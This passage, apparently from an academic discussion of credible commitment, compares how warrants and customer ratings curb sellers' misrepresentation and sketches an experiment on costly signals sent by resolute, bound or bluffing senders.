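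Lei and colleagues found that the sellers misrepresented quality when only customer ratings restrained them, and did so less when warrants were available. Warrants work on the same principle as A's deposit, but a seller's claims are much easier to check than A's. A buyer sees the quality of every item it buys and so knows when to challenge, whereas B has to challenge A to learn whether it was really bound.

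An experiment on commitment would have to hide from receivers whether each sender is resolute, bound or bluffing, and let all the senders send a costly signal. It would also have to record how the receivers respond, since the human receivers in Quek's 2016 experiment ignored the signal.
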